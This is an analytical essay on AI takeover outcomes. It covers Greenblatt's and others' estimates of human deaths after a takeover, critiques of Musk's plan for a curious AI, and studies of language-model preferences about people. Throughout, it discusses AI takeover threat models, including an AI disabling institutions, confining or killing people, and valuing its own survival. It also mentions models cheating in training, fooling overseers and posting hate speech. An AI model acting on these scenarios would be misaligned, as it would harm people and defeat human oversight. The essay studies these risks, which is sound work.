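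Figures in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) give almost the same answer. A probe that left today at the speed of light could eventually reach places now 16.6 billion light-years away, and each year of delay shortens that distance by one light-year. The volume within reach varies with the cube of the distance, so a year's delay loses 3 ÷ 16.6 billion of it, or about one part in 5.5 billion. A month's delay loses about 17 trillionths and a year's about 200 trillionths, both within Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth.

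Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, counts about 20 billion galaxies within reach, with at least 10²¹ stars. A month's delay would put about a third of a galaxy, or some 17 billion stars, out of an AI's reach. Leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for the Earth's sunlight would lose it less than a billionth of the output of one star. In absolute terms, then, an AI that planned to spread across the universe would lose far less from the gap than from the month's delay.

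### Whether caring a little means paying a little

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, developed Christiano's argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* in autumn 2025. He thinks keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and would very likely use well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually control. He puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20 per cent. That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is enough.

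He gives three reasons why it might fail. The AI could be too impatient to accept even a month's delay. Several AIs could be in an industrial race in which none could slow down without falling behind. Or an AI could have the motive but never act on it. Human organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities that need few resources but have nothing to do with their main work, and he thinks an AI might be too, although one rebuilding the whole planet might manage better.

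A reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that Greenblatt was not justified in inferring that an AI that cares slightly about something will spend a small share of its resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending one per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, the reader argued, an AI that valued the Earth but valued a galaxy more would take the galaxy, even if it already had billions of them.

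Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent will give up a small fraction of what it has, however much that is. People often care in this way. Few would kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy, even if they believed they could use it well. The reader agreed that this describes people but thought it unlikely to describe a very advanced AI, because an agent that ignored the size of what it was giving up would be worse at many other things.

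This disagreement seems to matter more than exactly how much the AI would lose by delaying. Two AIs could both care slightly about people and still act differently. One will always give up a billionth of its resources for them, so it accepts the month's delay. The other values humanity as much as a million stars, so it would leave a gap in the Dyson sphere but would not give up 17 billion stars. The formula with *k* doesn't distinguish between them, because it expresses the Earth's value as a fraction of the total without specifying whether that fraction shrinks as the total grows. Human behaviour shows that the first AI's more generous kind of caring is possible, but not that training would produce it in an AI.

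### How many people would die

In the 2023 discussion under Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI that had taken over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Together, these put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 33 per cent. When someone asked why his figure was so high, he said he now felt closer to a one-third chance that more than 99 per cent would die. He later edited his comment to put that chance at perhaps 20 per cent, and the chance that more than half would die at 40 per cent.

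In notes from 2025, Greenblatt estimated about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction after an AI takeover, and an expected death toll of about half of humanity. He built these figures from separate causes of death. He gave industrial expansion a 25 per cent chance of killing a large share of humanity and a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone. He added an 8 per cent chance of mass death and a 4 per cent chance of extinction from AIs that actively wanted to kill people or do something equally bad to them. If industrial expansion did not wipe people out, he expected the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of them on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. He described the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

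After further discussion, he commented on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that he had raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity from about 25 per cent to perhaps 35. He gave only a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough about people for people's own sake to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on them. He relied more on bargains with other civilisations, which he thought about 75 per cent likely to provide enough incentive, so long as the AIs cared about such bargains and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

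Others think survival is much less likely. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, with most of that coming from the possibility of trade with aliens. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", though they say their title does not express complete certainty.

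John Clark Levin, who discussed Greenblatt's notes on the forum LessWrong in 2026, expects about 89 per cent of people to die if AIs take over. He thinks outcomes in which about half of humanity dies are unlikely, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board.

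All these estimates assume that a takeover has happened, unlike a much-publicised figure from September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to align AI, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent. This being lower than Greenblatt's 25 per cent doesn't show that Hubinger is more optimistic. For example, if he thought a takeover in the next decade was 40 per cent likely and agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow, he would put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent.

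Researchers who all fear a takeover disagree about whether most people would survive it, though none of their numbers comes from a measurement. Greenblatt says it would be "totally insane" to rely on an AI's slight kindness.

### Institutions among the survivors

In Greenblatt's more hopeful outcomes, an AI has taken control but cares enough about people to keep them alive. That small intrinsic interest in people need not extend to their parliaments, courts or markets.

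Greenblatt thinks that, of the ways to keep people alive, preserving the Earth as it is would use the most resources, though still probably less than a billionth of what the AI has. Boiling the oceans and keeping people in shelters would use less, and scanning their brains and running them as software would use less still, perhaps a trillionth. An AI with only a slight preference for human survival might choose one of these last two options, and neither requires a working state. People in a shelter could elect a council and settle their quarrels in court, but the council would have no say over the shelter's size or whether it stayed open.

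Shulman thinks an AI could also offer more generous terms, letting survivors live beyond the Solar System and keep advanced technology, while giving up very little. But it would want to be sure that nobody built a rival superintelligence, which would limit what it allowed. It could leave people their schools, marriages, town councils and most of their property law, because none of these would threaten it. It could also let a national parliament keep meeting, as long as the parliament never passed a law the AI objected to. It would have reason to close or supervise any laboratory, chip factory or army that might threaten it.

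Institutions would matter more to the AI during the takeover. Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a time, and allies are more useful if they still have a government or a company to run. But the same institutions would also protect everyone else. Levin argues that armies, hospitals, power grids and supply chains keep deaths low until they fail, and that deaths then rise very quickly. An AI would therefore have an instrumental interest in disabling some institutions and keeping others on its side.

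An AI could also have a weak preference about institutions. The reader who wrote about peaches and apples asked why an AI that acted on weak preferences should act only on the one we like. Training might leave it with a weak preference for preserving people, but it might just as easily leave it with one for a growing economy on Earth, or for as much law-abiding behaviour as possible. An AI with the last of these might carefully preserve the courts but replace the people with others who never broke the law.

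## Musk's proposal to build an AI that finds humanity interesting

Christiano thinks a slight preference for human survival might be enough to save people, and that training might produce one by accident. Elon Musk wants to create such a preference deliberately. When he launched his company xAI in July 2023, he proposed making its AI as curious as possible, in the hope that it would keep humanity around because humanity is worth studying.

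### What Musk has said

xAI's first website gave the company's goal as understanding the true nature of the universe, according to Dezeen. Musk said an AI with that goal would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is "just much more interesting than not-humanity". Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, reports the comparison he had in mind: all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the Solar System put together are probably less interesting than people.

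Musk preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, partly because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI taught to be good might do the opposite, which people in the field call the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that there is little sign of this in real language models. He added that if it did happen, an AI taught to be curious could also do the opposite and prefer dull things like moon dust to cities.

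Musk's view has changed little since. *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*, in The News International, describes a video that circulated early in 2026 in which he still called a maximally curious AI the safest kind. *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (Newsio, 2025) reports that he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath in late 2025 that the three most important things for AI are truth, beauty and curiosity. The quotation site Quotewise has a longer version, in which he adds that an AI that cares about them "will care about us".

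Musk gave his fullest account in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks an AI has to exist and be curious to understand the universe, so it would want intelligence to spread and take many forms. It would also want to see where humanity goes next. Killing everyone, he said, would get the AI a minuscule increase in the number of robots, all identical, and lose it the information associated with humanity. Patel objected that people also try to understand the universe but do not help chimpanzees expand. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set aside protected areas for them.

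Musk does not expect people to stay in charge. He told Patel it would be foolish to assume that anyone could control AIs with a million times the intelligence of all living things. Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială* reports that he said much the same in August 2026 to the staff of Cursor, a programming-software company he had bought. He calls curiosity the best idea he has, but does not claim it is sure to work. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't.

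### Interest as bits saved

Musk has never defined "interesting", but Schmidhuber, who forecast that AIs would move into space, published a definition well before xAI existed. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes a learner that stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for a shorter description of it. Any regularity in the data makes a shorter description possible. For instance, someone who knows Newton's law of gravity can record the paths of a thousand falling apples in far fewer symbols than someone who writes down every position.

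The learner's reward is the number of bits it saves when its model of the data improves:

*r* = *C*(*p*_old, *h*) − *C*(*p*_new, *h*)

Here *h* is the learner's whole history of observations, and *C*(*p*, *h*) is the number of bits the learner needs to describe that history with model *p*. The learner tests the old and new models on the same history, so it gets no reward merely for collecting more data.

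By this measure, the view from a camera in a dark room and a screen of white noise are equally dull. The learner can soon predict the first completely and can never predict the second, so neither lets it improve. Schmidhuber's first version, in 1990, rewarded prediction errors, but he realised that this could keep a learner watching noise forever, so the next year he began to reward improvement instead. Rewarding improvement deals with one of Alexander's worries, that an AI with a mathematical definition of curiosity might replace people with random noise because noise is more complex.

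Suppose an AI receives a century of one country's records, including its newspapers, court judgments, land registers and private letters. Uncompressed, they take up 1,000 gigabits. In the first month the AI learns the language, the calendar and the way prices move, and can describe the same records in 400 gigabits. Its reward is the 600 gigabits saved. In the second month it works out how judges read statutes and how members of parliament follow their parties, which brings the total down to 300. In the third month it studies family feuds and office rivalries and saves another 20 gigabits. In the fourth it saves only 4, and much of what remains may be chance, such as a burst pipe that made a member miss a close vote.

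The records contain as much about human life in the fourth month as in the first, but studying them is 150 times less rewarding. Schmidhuber's prediction that AIs will be fascinated with people and then lose interest follows from this definition.

### Could a changing society stay interesting?

Musk could answer that an archive stands still and a country doesn't. He wants the AI to watch what people do next.

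Suppose the country produces another 10 gigabits of records every year. In a quiet year, the AI can already predict most of what happens. Learning some new slang and the effects of a new tax shortens its description of the year's records by only 0.1 gigabits. In a year with a revolution, describing events takes 6 gigabits with the old model, but only 3 after the AI has studied the new constitution and the new loyalties. That saves 3 gigabits, as much as thirty quiet years.

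A changing society could therefore stay rewarding for a very long time, but only by changing in ways the AI had not yet learned to predict. Schmidhuber's learner experiments as well as watches, so if the AI in the example could start a revolution with little effort, it would have a good reason to. Once people had settled down under the new constitution, it would have a reason to start another. An AI like this would take a far more active interest in institutions than the theorem-prover would.

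The AI would also compare the country with everything else it could study. Schmidhuber's learner gets bored with a subject, even one it could still learn from, when the same effort would save more bits elsewhere. If the country stands for all of humanity, and an AI that captures all the Sun's light saves 2.2 billion gigabits a year, the light that now reaches the Earth would save it one gigabit a year on average. The AI would then save more bits by leaving that light to people in a year of revolution, but not in a quiet year.

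But the average is misleading, because an AI would study the most rewarding subjects first and spend the last of its light on much poorer ones. If that last portion saved it only 0.05 gigabits a year, even a quiet human society would be a better use of it. This seems to be the most charitable reading of what Musk says about identical robots. An AI that already has billions of them learns nothing from one more, so people only have to be more interesting than whatever else the AI would do with a very small share of its resources.

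Musk's critics doubt that people would pass even this test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), asks why an AI bored with identical robots wouldn't make them different from each other. Patel had suggested a million varieties. Alexander thinks that after a thousand years of studying people, an AI might prefer to replace them with intelligent lizards. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the online supplement to their book, that for almost any set of values an AI might have, the most fascinating minds it could study would not be human.

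Schmidhuber's theory gives the critics some support, because his learner is rewarded as much for regularities it creates as for those it finds. A superintelligence might build an artificial world that revealed new patterns exactly as fast as it could learn them, which human history wasn't designed to do. But nobody knows whether an AI would run short of new things to build, or how much it would learn from the last of them. It seems clear that Musk usually compares people with the wrong things. He says people are more interesting than rocks, and Patel agreed, but the AI could make the rocks into something else.

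### Understanding the universe by emptying it

Mowshowitz points out that understanding the universe and being curious about it are different goals, though Musk talks about them as if they were the same. He writes that if an AI wants to know where humanity will go, the easiest answer to be sure of is "nowhere". In a similar example from Alexander, an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the Solar System might destroy the Solar System, because it could know everything about empty space.

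In terms of compression, these AIs seek a short description of the world, and a simpler world has a shorter one. Schmidhuber's learner aims to keep shortening its description, so an empty Solar System would be as boring to it as the dark room. The first kind of AI would have a reason to make human societies simpler, perhaps by giving every country the same laws and forbidding anyone to change them, while the second would have a reason to keep disrupting those societies. Both would probably change institutions such as parliaments, and the goal "understand the universe" could describe either kind.

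### Whether anyone could build it

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would be curious by default. They expect that it could form and test hypotheses without anything like fascination, just as chess programs win without the dedication that human players need. Schmidhuber partly agrees, accepting that an ideal learner would work out for itself when exploring was useful. But he recommends building curiosity in because real learners have limited computing power and may go a long time without any other reward. An AI that explored only when it was useful would have no more than an instrumental interest in people.

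Musk could accept all this, since he intends to build curiosity in deliberately. Alexander thinks nobody knows how to do that. Developers reward an AI for behaving in certain ways, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Alexander imagines an AI that finds lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity its makers can think of. It might still be curious only about things that already exist, and might then forbid people to have children because they would make the world more complicated.

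He adds that companies want AIs that follow instructions, so developers get years of practice at making AIs obedient before they have to deal with a superintelligence. They get much less practice at making AIs curious, because it is hard to see how a maximally curious AI would help with office work.

Patel pressed Musk on whether an AI good at finding the truth in physics would care about people at all, pointing out that the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany had excellent physicists. Musk replied that people trapped in such a system will do their physics within it. That may well be true, but it implies that someone can be rigorous about rockets and still build them for a terrible government. Patel also asked what would stop an AI from cheating in training by falsely claiming to have solved a problem. Musk said that nobody can fool physics, and that xAI is working on ways to trace an AI's mistakes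 and deceptions inside its network. Patel answered that an AI could still fool people about what it had done.

xAI itself has not relied on truth-seeking alone. The day before the launch of Grok 4, Grok attacked Jews in posts on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". As Hetzner reports, the company removed many of the posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. This tells us very little about how a curious superintelligence would behave. But it was a rule about what an AI may not say, which is close to the kind of programming Musk had warned against two years earlier.

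### Fruit flies and smallpox

Alexander argues that people could fare badly even if someone built a maximally curious AI and it found them fascinating. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he writes, and this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". The AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Even if it began by making everyone happy, it would eventually learn what happens to happy people and want to try something else. He notes that scientists have kept colonies of contented rats and have also measured how long rats swim before they drown.

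Curiosity may not require living subjects. Schmidhuber calls a learner's stored data "holy", since everything it can know depends on them, and says it should throw nothing away. A learner could follow this advice perfectly and still destroy whatever the data describe. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that valued its own history might preserve human brains in something like amber, or just keep a file of where people's atoms used to be. People have treated smallpox similarly, eradicating the disease but keeping the virus in two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, because scientists might still learn from it.

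Alexander also doubts that leaving a society intact is an efficient way to study it. He thinks an AI might dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and then run simulations. The simulated citizens might be as crude as those in the game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic.

The best reply to this comes from Schmidhuber's own formula. If an AI builds simulated citizens out of what it already knows about people, they will mostly do what it expects, and it will save very few bits by watching them. They could still surprise it somewhat, because simple rules can have consequences that are hard to foresee. Schmidhuber's example is pi, whose digits look random although a very short program can calculate them all. But if the simulation contained a mistake, what the AI learned from it would reflect that mistake. To find out whether its simulated parliament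 behaved like a real one, the AI would need a real one to compare it with. Musk told Patel that "reality is the best verifier" when talking about how to train AIs, and the point applies here as well.

It is unclear how long this would protect people. In simulations, the AI could run the same election a thousand times and change one thing each time, so it might keep the real society only until its simulations were free of errors. The simulations could also be detailed enough to contain people who suffer, and an AI that cared only about learning would have no reason to avoid that.

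A second reply is that killing everyone can't be undone. If the AI has almost finished studying people, it may still think there is a one per cent chance that it will later invent a method that would save another 1,000 gigabits but work only on a living society. That chance is worth 10 gigabits on average, so the AI should keep people alive if doing so reduces what it learns elsewhere by less than 10 gigabits. Musk's remark about losing information seems strongest when read this way, because it then applies even to an AI that doesn't find people interesting now, as long as the AI is unsure whether it might want to study them later.

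This is a real reason for a curious AI to be careful, but it could be careful without keeping eight billion people alive. A few thousand on an island, with a store of frozen embryos, might preserve most of what it could learn while using far fewer resources. The reason would also weaken as the AI became surer that it had nothing left to discover. And an AI that wanted to preserve its evidence might not let people change their own institutions. Conservation officers sometimes forbid the owner of a historic house to install plastic windows, and an AI might similarly forbid a country to amend its constitution.

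The chimpanzees in Musk's comparison survive in their reserves, but people decide where the boundaries run. When Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, Musk said he thought Grok would want human civilisation to expand, and that he would remind it, "that's your daddy".

Alexander thinks it would be safer to build an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it started to dissect people. An AI whose basic goal is curiosity would have no reason to obey that order. Musk would presumably answer that nobody will be able to give orders to a superintelligence. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that people do not have to depend on an AI finding them worth keeping, because governments could ban the development of superintelligence.

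### Interest and concern

Most of these objections rest on the difference between being interested in a society and being concerned about the people in it. Suppose two countries each save a curious AI one gigabit a year. In one, people live well, and in the other, they live in terror of the police. The AI has no preference between them, and it would prefer the second if that country saved it slightly more. An AI that was concerned about people would prefer the first, even if it had nothing left to learn there.

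Curiosity alone would lead an AI to value knowledge of human societies for its own sake, and the societies only as a source of that knowledge. Human scholars can view their subjects the same way. Historians find the Black Death extremely interesting, and a new outbreak on that scale would answer many of their questions. Almost none of them would want one, because they also care what happens to people.

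Musk seems to want Grok to care about people too, since a child who looks after an ageing father doesn't do it because the father is interesting. But then concern for people has to be a separate goal, and someone has to decide what it should include. For example, they would have to decide whether an AI that cared about people would let them keep a cruel law that most of them had voted for. Deciding that requires asking whose morality the AI should have, which Musk hoped in 2023 that curiosity would make unnecessary.

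## What present language models show about AI preferences concerning people and society

Musk wants developers to build an interest in humanity into an AI. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may already have one because they learn from human writing. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, nearly all of it by people and much of it about them. They then train it further on people's judgements of its answers to make it more helpful and less likely to do harm. An AI trained this way might care about human societies, unlike the theorem-prover.

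### Values absorbed from text

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that human text gives language models human values. Writers mostly say things their readers will find acceptable, so a model that learns to predict their words also learns to reproduce their values. He gives the example of a sentence that begins "Killing innocent people is". A model can complete it with "morally wrong" without consulting a moral rule, because that continuation is far more probable than "a type of motor sport".

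Heylighen thinks the same habit would make longer tasks safe. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips and which turned the world into them, people included. Heylighen says that a language model told to design a factory that made as many paperclips as possible would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training text makes that a plausible next step.

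Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, since they learn facts and values together. Bostrom could agree, because his thesis is only about which agents are possible. But Heylighen also argues that a superintelligence with a single goal, such as making paperclips, could not work. To judge every step by its effect on that goal, it would have to consider more possible futures than any computer could, a difficulty known as the frame problem. People avoid this problem because their many values tell them what to ignore.

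Heylighen illustrates the problem with chess, but the example seems to count against him. He estimates that a game allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, far too many to search. Chess programs still beat every human player, though their only goal is to win, because they use rough rules to judge which positions are promising. A superintelligence could use "get more money" and "avoid being switched off" as rough rules of the same kind, which is more or less what instrumental convergence predicts.

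Heylighen says that language models have "acquired preferences", whereas living things, which have to keep themselves alive, have inherent values. A language model produces answers for people and relies on data centre staff to keep its electricity on. Like Zador and LeCun, he therefore expects it to have no wish to survive or dominate. But if a model can learn kindness from human writing, it might also learn ambition, since that writing includes biographies of emperors as well as books on ethics. Heylighen answers that public writing usually condemns murder, theft and coups.

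A preference can be acquired and still be intrinsic. People learn to love a football club or a constitution from those around them, and then value it for its own sake. It is more useful to ask whether a model's preferences stay the same when someone rewords the question, and whether they affect its work when nobody is asking about them.

### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which state of the world they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and counted how often a model chose each outcome.

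They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. In the model they used, each outcome has an average utility *m* and a variance *v*, which measures how much its utility wobbles from one answer to the next. The probability of choosing the first outcome over the second is

*P* = Φ((*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*v*₁ + *v*₂))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose AI property rights have an average utility of 1, the parrot has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The language model should then choose property rights 84 per cent of the time. If the gap between the averages were 2, it should choose them 98 per cent of the time. When one set of utilities predicts nearly all of a model's choices, including some the researchers left out of the fit, the choices are coherent.

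Utility functions fitted larger models' preferences better. The largest models' preferences were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, less than one per cent of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested the models' preferences on 150 proposals for American public policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. The models had very similar preferences, which the researchers link to earlier reports that language models lean to the left. For comparison, they had one language model simulate more than 30 politicians and party averages. It may have simulated some of them badly, so the models' similarity to each other is better established than their exact position among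 the politicians.

These results suggest that present models have something like opinions about institutions. But a model could rank a policy highly for its own sake or because of what it leads to. Mazeika and colleagues built 20 scenarios in which a starting point led to a good or bad ending with known probabilities. The larger the model, the more it valued starting points according to their likely endings. So a model can rank a policy highly for instrumental reasons, and we can't tell from the ranking alone which policies it values as means and which as ends.

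### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The most disturbing result concerned human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes that saved different numbers of people in different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *N* is the number of lives, *b* is the utility of saving one, and *a* measures how much the number matters. The curves for OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it valued saving about ten people in the United States as much as saving one in Japan. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

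A large ratio, such as ten to one, can come from a mild preference between countries combined with little sensitivity to the number of people, rather than from a strong prejudice. Suppose *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as about ten American lives. If *a* were only 0.5, the same gap in *b* would give a ratio of about a hundred to one. The preference for Japan would be no stronger, but utility would depend less on the number of people.

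Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice was producing the inequality. They tested GPT-4o on the same 11 countries with two scales. On a four-point scale, where every point favoured one country or the other, GPT-4o again showed a hierarchy. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" every time.

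This rules out the simplest reading of the exchange rates, on which GPT-4o would openly give up ten Americans to save one Japanese person, but it doesn't rule out a slight bias. Someone might sincerely say that two strangers' lives are equally valuable and still favour one when forced to choose. Developers also train models to say that lives are equal, so "No preference" could be a learned answer. Mazeika and colleagues had expected that GPT-4o might deny its bias if asked directly. Slight preferences matter to Christiano's argument, which requires only that an AI care about people a tiny amount, but they are the hardest to distinguish from the effects of a questionnaire.

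Khan and colleagues gave five models survey questions on social and political topics, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that a model has a single ranking. They asked seven models which of two people a runaway car should kill. One of them, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but it would also sacrifice the old woman before the athlete. Random errors can occasionally produce such a cycle, but the researchers found more and larger inconsistencies than any single ranking with random errors could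 explain, even when they kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts". They suggest that it contains several rankings, each consistent, and draws on different ones at different times. Suppose a model ranks parliaments above courts above markets a third of the time, courts above markets above parliaments another third, and markets above parliaments above courts the rest. It will then prefer parliaments to courts, courts to markets, and markets to parliaments, each two times out of three. Majority votes can produce the same kind of circle, even when each voter's ranking is consistent.

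On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. For answers pooled from many people, it was about two and a half. Some of the models' apparent variety in moral outlook may be confusion rather than different outlooks absorbed from different authors. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about which American cities had more people took nearly five rankings, although only one ranking is correct. The models were also fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger ones were more coherent.

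Language models can also be inconsistent when they estimate what someone else wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, compared models' estimates of what a person would pay for each of two items with their estimates of what the person would pay to swap one for the other. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. An AI that wanted to give people what they want would need better estimates.

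### Preferences that don't change the work

If a model valued an outcome for its own sake, we might expect it to work harder to bring the outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven more recent models. They first repeated the forced choices, using policies and the lives of people of different nationalities and religions and of animals of different species. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted about 94 per cent of the choices they had held back. (This is compatible with what Chawla and colleagues found, since one ranking can predict most choices while the exceptions still follow a pattern.)

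Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They told the model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. The outcome came sometimes from the top third of the model's own ranking and sometimes from the bottom third. Other language models then judged which piece was better without being told what either would fund.

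In 8,400 comparisons, the work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since their work won 76.8 per cent of the time when the researchers simply urged them to make an effort. When winning would fund the kind of harm that developers train them to avoid, their work beat work with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time.

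The models wrote better when told to and worse when the purpose was harmful, but their own rankings of the outcomes had no visible effect on quality. This is good evidence against treating the rankings as strong goals. It is weaker evidence that the models don't care about people at all, because in three of the four subjects even the low-ranked outcomes saved lives. Similarly, a doctor might be slightly fonder of one country than another and still work equally hard for patients from both.

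### What Claude chooses, and what it talks about

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asks more directly what its models like to do. In May 2025 it included a welfare assessment in the system card for Claude Opus 4. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. According to *Section 5*, a summary of the assessment of the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, the company thinks it increasingly likely that models have some form of experience or welfare that matters. It also thinks that distress could make a model misbehave.

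To find out what Mythos Preview preferred, Anthropic compared 3,600 invented tasks in pairs. *Task Preferences*, another summary of the same assessment, reports that the best predictors of choices by every model Anthropic compared were how helpful, how harmless and how difficult a task was. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks most strongly, and it was the first model to clearly prefer complex work that it could explore on its own.

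One task Opus 4 ranked highly was writing instructions for a cheap, portable water filter for places hit by disaster or poverty. A model could choose that because it wants people to have clean water, or because training has rewarded it for that sort of request. To find out which, researchers could offer it a choice between a plain guide that villagers would use and a more impressive one that nobody would read. Zhou and Ackerman's competition was close to such a test, and it gave little sign that models work harder for outcomes they prefer. A liking for difficult, independent work is even weaker evidence of an interest in people, since the theorem-prover would presumably like such work too.

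Conversations between two copies of a model with no task might show what interests it. *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, discusses what happened when two copies of Claude talked to each other for long enough. The conversations tended to end in expressions of gratitude, unity and silence that sounded like Buddhism or another Eastern religion, a pattern Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor. The copies drew on human religious writing, but their conversations didn't drift towards courts or elections.

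When two copies of Claude talk, each responds to the other's last message, so a small tendency towards warm agreement can grow with every turn. That these conversations end in bliss therefore doesn't show that Claude wants to reach it. If the copies had been following the preferences they showed over tasks, they should have ended up working on practical problems, such as designing water filters.

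Models' reports about themselves are an uncertain guide too. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Opus 5, released in July, put the chance that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake, at 41 per cent. Mythos Preview had put its own chance at 24 per cent. After Anthropic gave Opus 5 a draft of its system card and many internal documents, its estimate fell to between 15 and 35 per cent. Mowshowitz thinks the choice of documents biased the result, though revising an estimate on new evidence is reasonable in itself. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, he writes that an earlier model, Opus 4.7, seemed to him to be warning that its reports about its own preferences were only the approved answers.

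### Two million agents on a social network

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Only AI agents, which are language models that can take actions as well as answer questions, are supposed to post there. They can also start communities, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) cites later figures from the site's homepage of over 2.8 million agents, about 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. On those figures, well over a million agents have never started a discussion.

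The agents that did post often wrote about people. According to press reports cited in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), they discussed their tasks, the novelty of being watched, and their operators, whom they called "my human". This could show an interest in people, though an assistant that spends its day working for one person has little else to write about.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the customs of particular communities and enforced them on others, including agents from elsewhere on the site. Enforced customs are the beginnings of an institution. In other ways, Moltbook differed from human societies. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reviews work by Wang and colleagues, who found that the top tenth of posts received 96.64 per cent of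 all upvotes, a much more unequal distribution than is usual among people.

But people, not the agents, designed the forum, the voting and the reputation scores, following Reddit. The models had also learned from a great deal of online discussion, so on a site that looks like Reddit they are most likely to write something like Reddit posts, including complaints about rule-breakers. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* asks whether this activity is social in any meaningful sense or an "as-if performance". Having agents share a scarce resource, with no forum or rules to start from, would give a better idea of whether they build human institutions without being prompted to.

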